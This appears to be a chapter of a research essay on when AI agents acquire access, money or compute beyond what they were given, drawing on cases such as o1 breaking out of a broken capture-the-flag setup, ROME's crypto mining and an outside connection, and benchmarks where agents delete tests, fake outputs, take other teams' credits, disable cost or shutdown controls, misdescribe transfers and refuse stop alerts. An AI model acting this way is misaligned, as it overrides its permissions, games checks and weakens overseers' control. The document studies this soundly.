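OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) while working on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times the 31 million that Claude used for its partial result. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra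 model. Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million at that price, though OpenAI used an unreleased model whose real cost may be quite different.

Much less information is available about the successful proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasises that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's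 computing he used, and argues, without giving figures, that an ordinary subscription would not have been enough.

These cases show roughly how much is sufficient, but not how much is necessary, since someone else might manage with less. Willison notes that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related fluid problems for almost a year with the help of commercially available AI. Williams reports that in November the two announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Ten thousand agents working at once may therefore have been a way to get an answer within days rather than a requirement for getting one.

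The cases are weaker evidence about what an unbounded optimizer would take, because people decided how much the agents could have. The agents would have had 10,000 computers whether they would have chosen more or none. OpenAI's staff launched the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems. When some agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved others to Navier–Stokes, and later switched to a newer version of the model. The agents worked in isolation and could read only a stored copy of the internet.

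Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis looks even less like the thought experiment. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee who had set the task, asked it to try again and kept sending messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". An agent that cared only about finding a proof would not have needed this encouragement. But Claude's developers trained it to do many things besides proving theorems, so we can't infer from its reluctance to continue how an agent with a single goal would behave.

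### Checking a proof

Both companies' systems spent a lot of effort checking their results. OpenAI used another 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Claude had its subagents search for counterexamples, re-prove the partial result from scratch and download 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before. It then recommended that a human number theorist examine the work.

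Claude also spent 11 days writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents proved 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Less than 3% went unused, so there was little sign of agents stockpiling theorems in case they became useful.

People did most of the final checking of the Riemann proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. They used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming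 languages.

Using a variety of checkers served the same purpose as using different cameras to count the paperclips, since a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had recently become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Developers still built more checkers, bringing the total to 36, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

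In principle, somebody could check the program that checked that proof, and then check whatever they used to check the program. The Lean and Mathlib communities instead declared "full confidence" and congratulated Alpöge, because they had other things to do and their remaining doubt was already extremely small. An optimizer with even a slight reason not to keep checking could stop at a similar point when its goal is a proof. It may have to check for much longer when its goal is to improve a company's reputation or keep a city safe, because no program can confirm that it has succeeded.

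## What single agents have built, and when

The agents that worked on famous proofs in 2026 used the computers people had given them, but other agents have taken access, money or computing power that nobody gave them. This sometimes happened unexpectedly during ordinary development and sometimes in experiments that gave them the opportunity. Most of what these agents set up was small, but these cases are the best available evidence on when an agent sets up infrastructure beyond what it was given.

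### Cheating without building

A cleaning robot that earns a point for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt could earn every point by covering the camera. This is specification gaming, but it requires a cloth at most and gives the robot no additional money, access or help.

Language models cheat on software tests in much the same way. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave models a series of maintenance jobs on a simulated computer, each with an automatic test. After struggling with one job for 15 turns, GPT-5.2 deleted the test. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that returned the answers the test expected. The fake is a borderline case because the model built something, but as a substitute for the result rather than a way to produce it. Grok 4 Fast did almost none of this. It gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns and never opened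 the test files, so it didn't know what the tests checked.

### Necessary, useful or neither

When an agent sets up a side structure, such as a bank account or a program that keeps running, we can ask whether the task needed it.

Suppose a plumber comes to fix a boiler and finds the front door jammed. Climbing in through a window is necessary, because he can't reach the boiler any other way. Borrowing a lamp from the neighbours is useful but not necessary, because he could do the job more slowly without it. Stealing the silver is neither, because it doesn't help him fix the boiler.

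A structure is necessary if it is a landmark, given the actions available to the agent at the time. It is useful if it makes success more likely, faster or better than the agent's best alternative would. Neither property implies that the agent has permission to build it.

### o1 and the broken test

In 2024 OpenAI tested an early version of its o1 model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant breaks into a computer to find a secret message. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) recounts one challenge in which the target failed to start. The model explored the network, found that it could reach the service that ran the test's computers, and used that service to start the target. According to OpenAI's report, which ZME Science quotes, the network was misconfigured, but the company's security did not depend on that barrier.

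The task as designed did not require this wider access. But after the target failed, the model could not complete the challenge with the access it was supposed to have. In the same way, money became a landmark in the paperclip workshop when the ore ran out. A forecaster who studied only the challenge description would have missed the requirement, because the description assumed a working target.

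OpenAI called the behaviour benign and typical of the troubleshooting it expects from its models, but also said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power-seeking". *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* treats it as reward hacking, in which the model pursued the secret message and ignored the rules of the competition. These descriptions are compatible, because the model used access to the management service as a means of pursuing the message by a route the designers had not intended, which is specification gaming. Neither description requires the model to have sought access for any purpose beyond this challenge.

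In a later, similar case reported by Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity challenge, and the model set off a security alert by trying to get into the system that ran the test. Broken tasks also contributed to the July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 agents shared a message board.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, a language model designed to work as an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

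The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs recorded the steps the agent had taken to cause them. In the most striking case, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the team's control over the server. The team also found that processors meant for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency.

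None of the task prompts asked for a connection or for mining, and the team states that the tasks required neither. It also calls both "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. These statements are consistent if the agent's acts were useful but not necessary. But the phrase is ambiguous, because an instrumental act is a means to something and a side effect is not.

The team gives no evidence that the mining was useful. It could have helped with a task only if the agent could collect the money and spend it on something the task required, and it took processors away from the agent's own training. The outside connection could more easily have been useful, for example to fetch files or to support the mining.

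At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different about the records:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted money or computing power for its task | Steps that connect the proceeds to the task, and more mining in tasks where money would help |
| Training rewarded mining by accident | Higher scores for episodes with mining than for similar ones without it, and more mining as training continued |
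| The agent misunderstood its task or repeated a familiar pattern | Mining mostly in tasks about servers or security, with no attempt to collect the money |
| Somebody else's instructions reached the agent | A request to mine in a file the agent had read, and an account that belonged to an outsider |

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with accidental reward, in which models found some exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more and more. The irregular timing of ROME's violations does not fit this explanation well, because a habit that training kept strengthening should become more frequent. But a changing mix of tasks could have hidden such a trend.

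Some evidence suggests that the model misunderstood its task. According to a later post on X, which readers attributed to Alibaba, a model investigating unusual processor use had simulated a miner so that it would have something suspicious to investigate. If so, mining was useful only for a version of the task that the model had made up. But the post also claims that everything stayed inside an isolated test environment, which is hard to reconcile with the connection to an outside computer.

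The times of the violations match the agent's own steps, so a separate intruder is unlikely to have caused them. The agent could still have been following hidden instructions in a file it read.

The agent may not have been ROME. The team describes the incident in a passage about preparing training data, and stronger models, including Claude, generated some of the examples that ROME learned from. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (Axios, 2026) reports that the team has since tightened the restrictions on the model. The team did not immediately respond to Axios' questions.

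Researchers could resolve much of this from the logs. They could learn more by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only whether the side structure is necessary, useful or neither.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran an experiment of this kind in simulated workplaces. They gave AI agents seven office jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules:

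| Job | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a financial ledger through its audit | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall | Take credits from another team |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a privileged account other than the assigned one |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before cost controls end it | Disable the controls |
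| Submit an analysis before its computer is retired | Interfere with the shutdown |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for its own later sessions |

Several of these shortcuts are small-scale versions of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Others are just convenient ways to break a rule. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to discover it by exploring the files and tools.

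Ten models did every job in eight variants, three times each, which makes 7 × 8 × 10 × 3 = 1,680 runs. A program decided whether the agent had taken the shortcut by inspecting the state of the simulated workplace at the end, so the result did not depend on what the agent wrote about its intentions. The counts below come partly from the differences between variants that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report:

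| Variant | Conditions | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| B | As A, but somebody is watching | 6 (2.9%) |
| C | As A, but the rules are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| E | As D, with the stakes put in existential terms | 3 (1.4%) |
| F | As A, but the rules permit the shortcut | 17 (8.1%) |
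| G | As F, but the shortcut is useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| H | As A, but the official route is blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rules permitted it in 18 of those runs and were vague in 14. In the five variants that clearly forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 54 of 1,050 runs, also 5.1%.

The rate varied widely by model and by job. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three jobs (the budget shortfall, the software rollout and the retiring computer) accounted for 73 of the cases. The 5.1% average is therefore usually a poor forecast for a particular agent doing a particular job.

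### Blocking the permitted route

For prediction, the comparison between A and H matters most. The shortcut is forbidden in both variants, but in H the official procedure cannot work, which raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical did not raise the rate, and adding existential language lowered it by half a point, a difference of one run.

These results may reflect how much the shortcut could help. When the official route was open, it succeeded 95.7% of the time, so a shortcut could raise the agent's chance of success by at most 4.3 percentage points. That gain remained small even when success mattered more. When the official route is blocked, the shortcut may be the agent's only chance. None of the eight variants combined a blocked route with critical stakes, so the experiment does not show whether stakes matter in that case.

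The eight variants also cover all three answers to the question about the plumber. In G the shortcut is neither necessary nor useful, and agents took it once in 210 runs. In A and F it is useful, and agents took it in 1.9% of runs when it was forbidden and 8.1% when it was allowed. In H no official route worked, and agents took the shortcut in 17.6% of runs even though it was forbidden. The low figure for G suggests that agents in these jobs seldom chose a tool at random. Random choice could still explain ROME's behaviour, because ROME learned from more than a million recorded runs, and behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs would turn up about ten times in a million.

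Even in H, agents declined the shortcut more than four-fifths of the time, and most of them left the job unfinished. A forecaster who knows the landmarks therefore still can't tell whether an agent will insist on succeeding. In the budget job, for example, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both tried the official measures and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said the finance department could sort it out later.

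Agents usually tried the official route before taking a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the records of all 86 cases, and the review confirmed that in 83 of them the agent had taken a shortcut to get its job done. Two of the other three were probably false alarms, caused by a detector that misclassified reading a file as changing it. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain most cases, though opening a document does not prove that an agent took it in.

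Two other cases, both from Kimi K2.6, came closer to what o1 did. In one, the model edited the record that marked the official route as blocked. In the other, it stopped a support service so that the approved handover tool would work without it. The scoring program had marked both runs invalid because the agent had tampered with the experiment's setup, and the researchers added them to the total by hand.

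### Giving the agent a way to stop

If agents take shortcuts when the official route is blocked, designers could try giving them an acceptable way to fail. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested this on the two Gemini models, using the three jobs that had produced most of the shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The number fell to 4 when the researchers added a tool for reporting the obstacle and accepted such a report as a finished job.

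We would expect this from the planning model, since an agent that can finish by filing a report does not need the shortcut. But necessity can't be the whole explanation, because a reminder to report obstacles also brought the number down to 4, even though the job was still impossible. Spelling out the relevant rule in the prompt had the same effect.

The effect was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 7 shortcuts in 9 runs to none or one, depending on the measure. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 3 or 4. One agent overrode the maintenance controls, completed the rollout and then filed a report about the obstacle. Eighteen runs per measure are too few to rank the measures, but the results suggest that a forecaster should look at how an agent can give up as well as how it can succeed.

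### What the benchmark leaves uncertain

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues emphasise that they measured behaviour, not motives. They found no direct evidence of agents making coherent plans against their users. Some agents misdescribed their actions; Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers do not treat such misdescriptions as proof of deliberate deception.

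Variant H also has a weakness, because it blocks the official route but leaves the agent a way around the obstacle. The 15.7-point rise therefore depends on how these particular jobs work. If there had been no way around, the agent would have taken no shortcuts, however strongly it pursued the goal.

The jobs were also short, with no real users, no lasting consequences and no other agents to work with. Each model did each variant of each job only three times. A model may have detected that it was in a test without mentioning it, although the researchers found clear signs of such detection in only 11 of the 1,680 records. The researchers warn against reading the results as estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use.

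Yufei He and colleagues published an earlier benchmark, InstrumentalEval, in 2025 to test the narrower question of whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues rate its scenarios as less realistic than their own and say it measures a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. A high score might mean only that a model is good at thinking of instrumental strategies. *Instrumental Choices* separates ability from tendency better, because the same model does the same job with the shortcut useful, useless or indispensable. Because the two benchmarks are designed differently, a higher rate on one than on the other would not establish that models had become better or worse behaved.

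### Taking more than the task needs

Azarm and colleagues measured something closer to infrastructure profusion in *SysAdmin* (July 2026). They counted an act as power-seeking only if it went beyond the minimum a job required. A model could use administrator rights if its job required them, but also giving itself a permanent way back in would count as power-seeking. The benchmark therefore covers useful and pointless structures but excludes necessary ones.

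Seven models each did ten jobs in a row under four sets of conditions, with ten repetitions, for 2,800 jobs in total. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of all jobs. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's rate seems to come from confusion. The model could see a list of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it would start the next without waiting for instructions, guessing the task from its title.

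In some conditions, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The threat did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 2% of jobs with no warning and 1% with the threat alone. When the researchers said they would look out for cheating, it flagged 2.1%, with or without the threat. Each condition had 700 jobs, so these percentages represent only 7 to 15 cases, and the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

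The threat did change how one model worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its pass rate had fallen to 69%, it went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier and openly stated that its goal was to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues class this as self-preservation. A conscientious employee would also do roughly the same, and the model did not conceal anything or give itself extra rights.

Difficulty mattered more. The judge flagged 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. This is partly because the longer jobs gave a model at least three times as many chances to do something it shouldn't. Gemini's confusion may account for some of the rest. Still, the pattern is consistent with the blocked routes in *Instrumental Choices*, because if a model is still working after 16 turns, the obvious approach has probably failed.

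Azarm and colleagues also sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The models' stated reason was that the message might be a trick, although the behavior looks like the tendency to protect one's present goals that Omohundro predicted. Claude objected that the alert had come from the user and not from the system, but the researchers could not send it a system message mid-conversation. They recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking.

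The low overall rate depends on some debatable choices. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models under test. It ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. The researchers checked only a sample of the jobs it had passed as harmless, then assumed it was right about all 2,749.

### Does usefulness predict behaviour?

In *Instrumental Choices*, agents almost entirely stopped taking a permitted shortcut when it was made useless. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives less support to the idea that agents respond to whether an act will work. The study used 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant that chose messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant.

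The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and estimated how much each changed the odds of an act that people would disapprove of. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles them, as does going from 33% to 50%. Blocking the official route in *Instrumental Choices* multiplied the odds by about 11. Making the permitted shortcut useful multiplied them by about 18, though that figure rests on a single case in variant G.

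Järviniemi and colleagues found that changing whether the act would achieve its purpose had only small effects. Giving the model an explicit goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and what people wanted, had much larger ones. When either of these had a clear effect, it increased disapproved behaviour 92% of the time. More capable models were also more sensitive to goal conflict, though some of this sensitivity may have an innocent explanation. In a setting about buying processors, for example, the newest Claude models reacted to the conflict by asking the user for clarification when they should have sent an email.

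Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect of usefulness as some evidence that models respond more to the most prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They caution that their descriptions of conflicts and threats often ran to several paragraphs, while the clues about whether an act would work were subtler. They did not check systematically whether the models noticed those clues. They had also adjusted the settings until disapproved behaviour appeared, because early versions produced almost none.

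The behaviors tested in the two studies also served different purposes. In *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut helped the agent finish the job its user had assigned. Suppressing the message about discontinuation would have helped the assistant survive, which was not part of its job. Agents may respond strongly to what helps with an assigned task and weakly to what would help them in general. This would also fit the *SysAdmin* result, in which a threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. If so, a forecaster can learn more from the details of the task, especially where the permitted route might fail, than from a general list of things every agent should want.

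## What rivals add: tools and shelters in hide-and-seek

In the simulated office jobs, researchers decided which routes to block, and the obstacles stayed in place. A rival, however, learns from losing and tries something new. In 2019, before language models could work as agents, OpenAI studied how rivals affect what agents build by having simulated players teach themselves hide-and-seek. The players were primitive by 2026 standards, but the experiment is still a useful test of prediction because some of the researchers' expectations about what the players would build were wrong.

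### The game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. The players could move the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange objects. Nobody scored during this preparation phase. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gained a point if the whole team was out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena. Players earned nothing for touching a box, so they had a reason to move one only if doing so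 affected who could see whom.

The players began by moving at random and improved through self-play, in which a program learns by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Each player therefore always has opponents near its own level of skill. When the hiders find a strategy that works, the seekers have a new problem to solve, and their solution becomes the hiders' next problem. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), by Joel Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind, calls a series of challenges that the players create for each other, without anyone designing it, an autocurriculum.

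### Six stages

The players went through six stages. The figures below are approximate running totals of training games. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

| Stage | What the players learned | Games so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run | from the start |
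| 2. Shelters | Hiders block themselves in with boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp locking | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6. Box locking | Hiders lock every box before the seekers can move | 458 million |

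Box surfing exploited a gap in the hiders' defence, since seekers could still climb a locked ramp even though they couldn't move it. The seekers learned to bring a box to the ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box. They then held on to the box as they moved, and it carried them across the arena to the shelter.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulator let players apply a force to themselves whether or not they were standing on the ground. A player on top of a box could therefore push itself along and take the box with it, which would not work with a real box.

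### A forecast that failed

The researchers had expected chasing and forts, and the first four stages did not surprise them. They thought ramp locking would be the last stage, which was reasonable because the hiders had a closed shelter and the seekers could no longer bring a ramp to it. But they were working from an incomplete list of actions, like the workshop model that left out theft. The researchers had written the rules of the game themselves, yet OpenAI wrote that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

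The long wait for box surfing also made the forecast look better than it was. Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock ramps, nearly two and a half times as many games as they had needed to reach that point. Anyone who stopped the experiment at 300 million games would have reported that the forecast was correct.

Hiders also discovered that they could push a ramp through the wall and out of the arena by shoving it into a corner at the right angle. Dharna and colleagues report that in the earliest versions the floor went on forever, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it for the whole game. The seekers could never catch up, so the hiders did not need a shelter. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

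In another variant, Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build one large fort. The hiders never did, and trapped the seekers instead. In hindsight this makes sense, because the hiders needed a barrier between themselves and the seekers, and it could go around either team.

### What the rules determine and what the rival determines

In each of these cases, the purpose of a structure was much easier to predict than its form. The hiders always had to block the seekers' line of sight. This requirement is the closest thing the game has to a landmark, and anyone could derive it from the reward alone, but a shelter is only one way to meet it. Similarly, once seekers can climb, hiders need to keep them from using the ramps. They did this by locking the ramps at the edge or pushing them out through the wall. In a simpler arena where players could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled them inside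 the shelter.

Most of the structures also made sense only in response to something the other team could already do:

| Structure | What a forecaster would need to know, besides the reward |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The arena is closed, and the seekers can give chase |
| Ramp against the shelter | The hiders build shelters that are open at the top |
| Locked ramps | The seekers use ramps |
| Box as a vehicle | The ramps are locked, and a player can move a box while standing on it |
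| Every box locked | The seekers ride boxes |

Time spent on a defence that nobody tests is wasted. Suppose that hiders who spend the whole preparation phase on their shelter stay hidden in 90% of games against seekers who cannot use ramps, but in only 20% against seekers who can. If they lock the ramps first, they have less time for the shelter and stay hidden in 80% of games against either kind. When a proportion q of seekers can use ramps, locking them is worthwhile if

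0.8 > 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q,

which means that q must be greater than 1/7, or about 14%. Below that, a good hider leaves the ramps alone. The reward and the physics are the same in both cases, and only the opponents are different.

A forecaster who assumed perfect play would have predicted too much infrastructure for the first 380 million games of hide-and-seek. The rules are fixed and one side's gain is the other's loss, so a forecaster could in principle work out the best strategy against a perfect opponent from the rules alone, without any information about the actual opponents. A perfect hider would have prepared for box surfing from the first game. The hiders in the experiment could have locked every box at any time, but they learned to do so only after seekers began riding them.

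### Taking the rival's learning away

OpenAI compared its players with agents that had no opponents and earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. Those agents moved objects about with no apparent purpose and built nothing like a shelter. But they also had no reason to hide, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having a rival from that of having a goal.

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) describes a cleaner test with a different game. An attacker designs units that advance down ten lanes towards four defenders, who try to survive as long as possible. Hill trained both sides together for 500 games, then trained each side separately against an opponent that acted at random, with the same goals and rules. The table shows how often four strategies appeared in a game, averaged over 100 runs.

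| Strategy | Rival also learning | Rival acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker puts a tough unit in front of a dangerous one | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| Attacker sends units down both sides at once | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Defenders spread out to cover several threats | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders concentrate on one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |

The result is strongest for the defenders. Their games against a random attacker lasted 216 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned, so they had more chances to use each strategy and still used it less. Per step, they spread out about 50 times as often against a learning attacker as against a random one. The evidence is weaker for the attacker, which beat random defenders in 14 steps and so had little time to use its strategies. If its chance of shielding one unit with another had been the same at every step, it would still have done so in about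 half of these short games. Shorter games therefore explain only part of the fall to 21.2%.

### How repeatable an arms race is

Forecasters would like to know whether agents that build in response to rivals go through the same arms race every time. In hide-and-seek, the early stages seem to be repeatable. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for training agents on thousands of processors, reran the game and reports the same first four stages in the same order.

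Other arms races depend more on chance. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) evolved two armies against each other. In one run, the red army's use of attacks on the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40% over 16 generations, while the blue army put more of its effort into healing archers. Neither tactic was significant in the other two runs.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of runs, in which a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game where programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model had to evolve a program that could beat all the previous winners. Across 96 independent runs, the winners became more alike in how they performed against a fixed set of human-written opponents, but their code did not. The trend was weak and visible only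 across many combined runs. The result fits the pattern in hide-and-seek, where the players' needs were easier to predict than their solutions.

The Core War results also depended on which rivals a program had met. When the model trained a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones, the collection as a whole could beat or tie with 96.3% of them, but the average program managed only 27.9%. Training against a succession of rivals produced more versatile programs. When each new program faced only the latest winner, the results often formed cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Making each new program face all the earlier winners cut these cycles by 77%. A forecaster therefore can't assume there will be a final stage, because a defence can disappear when rivals no longer face old threats, and later come back.

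### Variety, scale and a head start

The six stages of hide-and-seek also depended on variety in training. Normally, the walls and the numbers of players and boxes changed from game to game. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, fewer stages appeared, and some of the strategies were cruder. Hiders sometimes ran away and used boxes as movable walls.

Whether the players learned to lock ramps also depended on batch size, which is the amount of experience the program collects before each update to its behaviour. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the players did not learn it within the games they were allowed. With batches of 32,000 or more, they learned it after a similar number of games, and larger batches took less time. The rules, reward and opponents' starting abilities were identical, so a researcher who ran only a small trial could have concluded that this arena did not lead to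 ramp locking.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, found something similar when they varied the size of the world. Their agents had no reward. They lived, reproduced with small mutations and died, in populations of up to about 60,000. Some behaviours appeared only in large worlds. Others, such as long trips inland to gather resources, appeared in small worlds too but less reliably.

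Agents that already know about ramps and walls need far less practice. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the hide-and-seek experiment with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained AI model that saw the arena through a simulated camera. After each round of five games, the agents wrote notes for their successors on what had gone wrong. The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps by round 10 (at most 50 games).

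*AgentGarten* warns against comparing these figures directly with the 25 million and 100 million games of 2019, because the earlier players had to learn from scratch that objects block the view. The model may also have been trained on accounts of the original experiment. The result still matters for forecasting, because the long gaps between stages in 2019 gave observers plenty of time to notice each new strategy, and they would have much less time with agents like these.

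### Skills that stayed in the arena

Baker and colleagues tested whether their trained hide-and-seek players could use their skills on five new tasks, comparing them with untrained agents and agents trained only to explore. The hide-and-seek players did best on three of the five, but only by a small margin. OpenAI concluded that the players could move objects precisely enough to build a shelter during the game, but could not use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of extra training. OpenAI suspected that the players had learned their skills in a tangled form that was hard to adapt.

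The computer scientist Marc Toussaint also asked, in Quanta Magazine, whether such work produces agents suited to one niche or agents that can solve unfamiliar problems. The 2019 agents are closer to the first kind. Their shelters are evidence of what competition can produce in a given setting after enough practice, but little evidence of what the same agents would build in a new one.

Competition has since produced skills that transfer better. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, rewarded simulated drones for winning races, and the drones learned to overtake and block their opponents. These skills transferred to real drones more reliably than those of drones trained alone and rewarded for progress along the course. The real drones were still performing the task they had been trained for, however. *SPIRAL* (2025) came closer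 to what OpenAI had hoped for. Language models that played competitive games against themselves improved by up to 10% on tests of academic reasoning, with no further training on the subjects tested. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, these models had already been trained on a wide range of text.

### Teammates and shared tools

The hiders also had to work together. They shared a reward, but each acted on what it could see and remember for itself. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders divided the labour, and that teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a hider working alone. Each member of a team of three therefore locked, on average, less than half as many boxes as a lone hider, so a forecast that multiplied one hider's output by three would have been more than double the actual figure. Some of the shortfall is probably because an arena has only so many boxes worth locking,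 and some may be because teammates got in each other's way.

Hide-and-seek rewards agents for keeping tools from their rivals, because anything that helps one team hurts the other. Rivals in other settings do not always do this. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents shared a world in which they could fight over resources but also benefit from each other's work, and 90% of the time they used tools that other agents had made. An agent in such a world may not need to build a tool that its neighbour has left lying around, and it has less reason to lock one away.

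## How divided work creates a need for coordination

In hide-and-seek, at most three hiders divided the work within one small arena. When a job is bigger or involves more workers, each worker knows less about what the others are doing, and the group needs things that a single worker would not need. Most of these needs would remain even if the workers were identical copies with the same goal.

### What goes wrong without it

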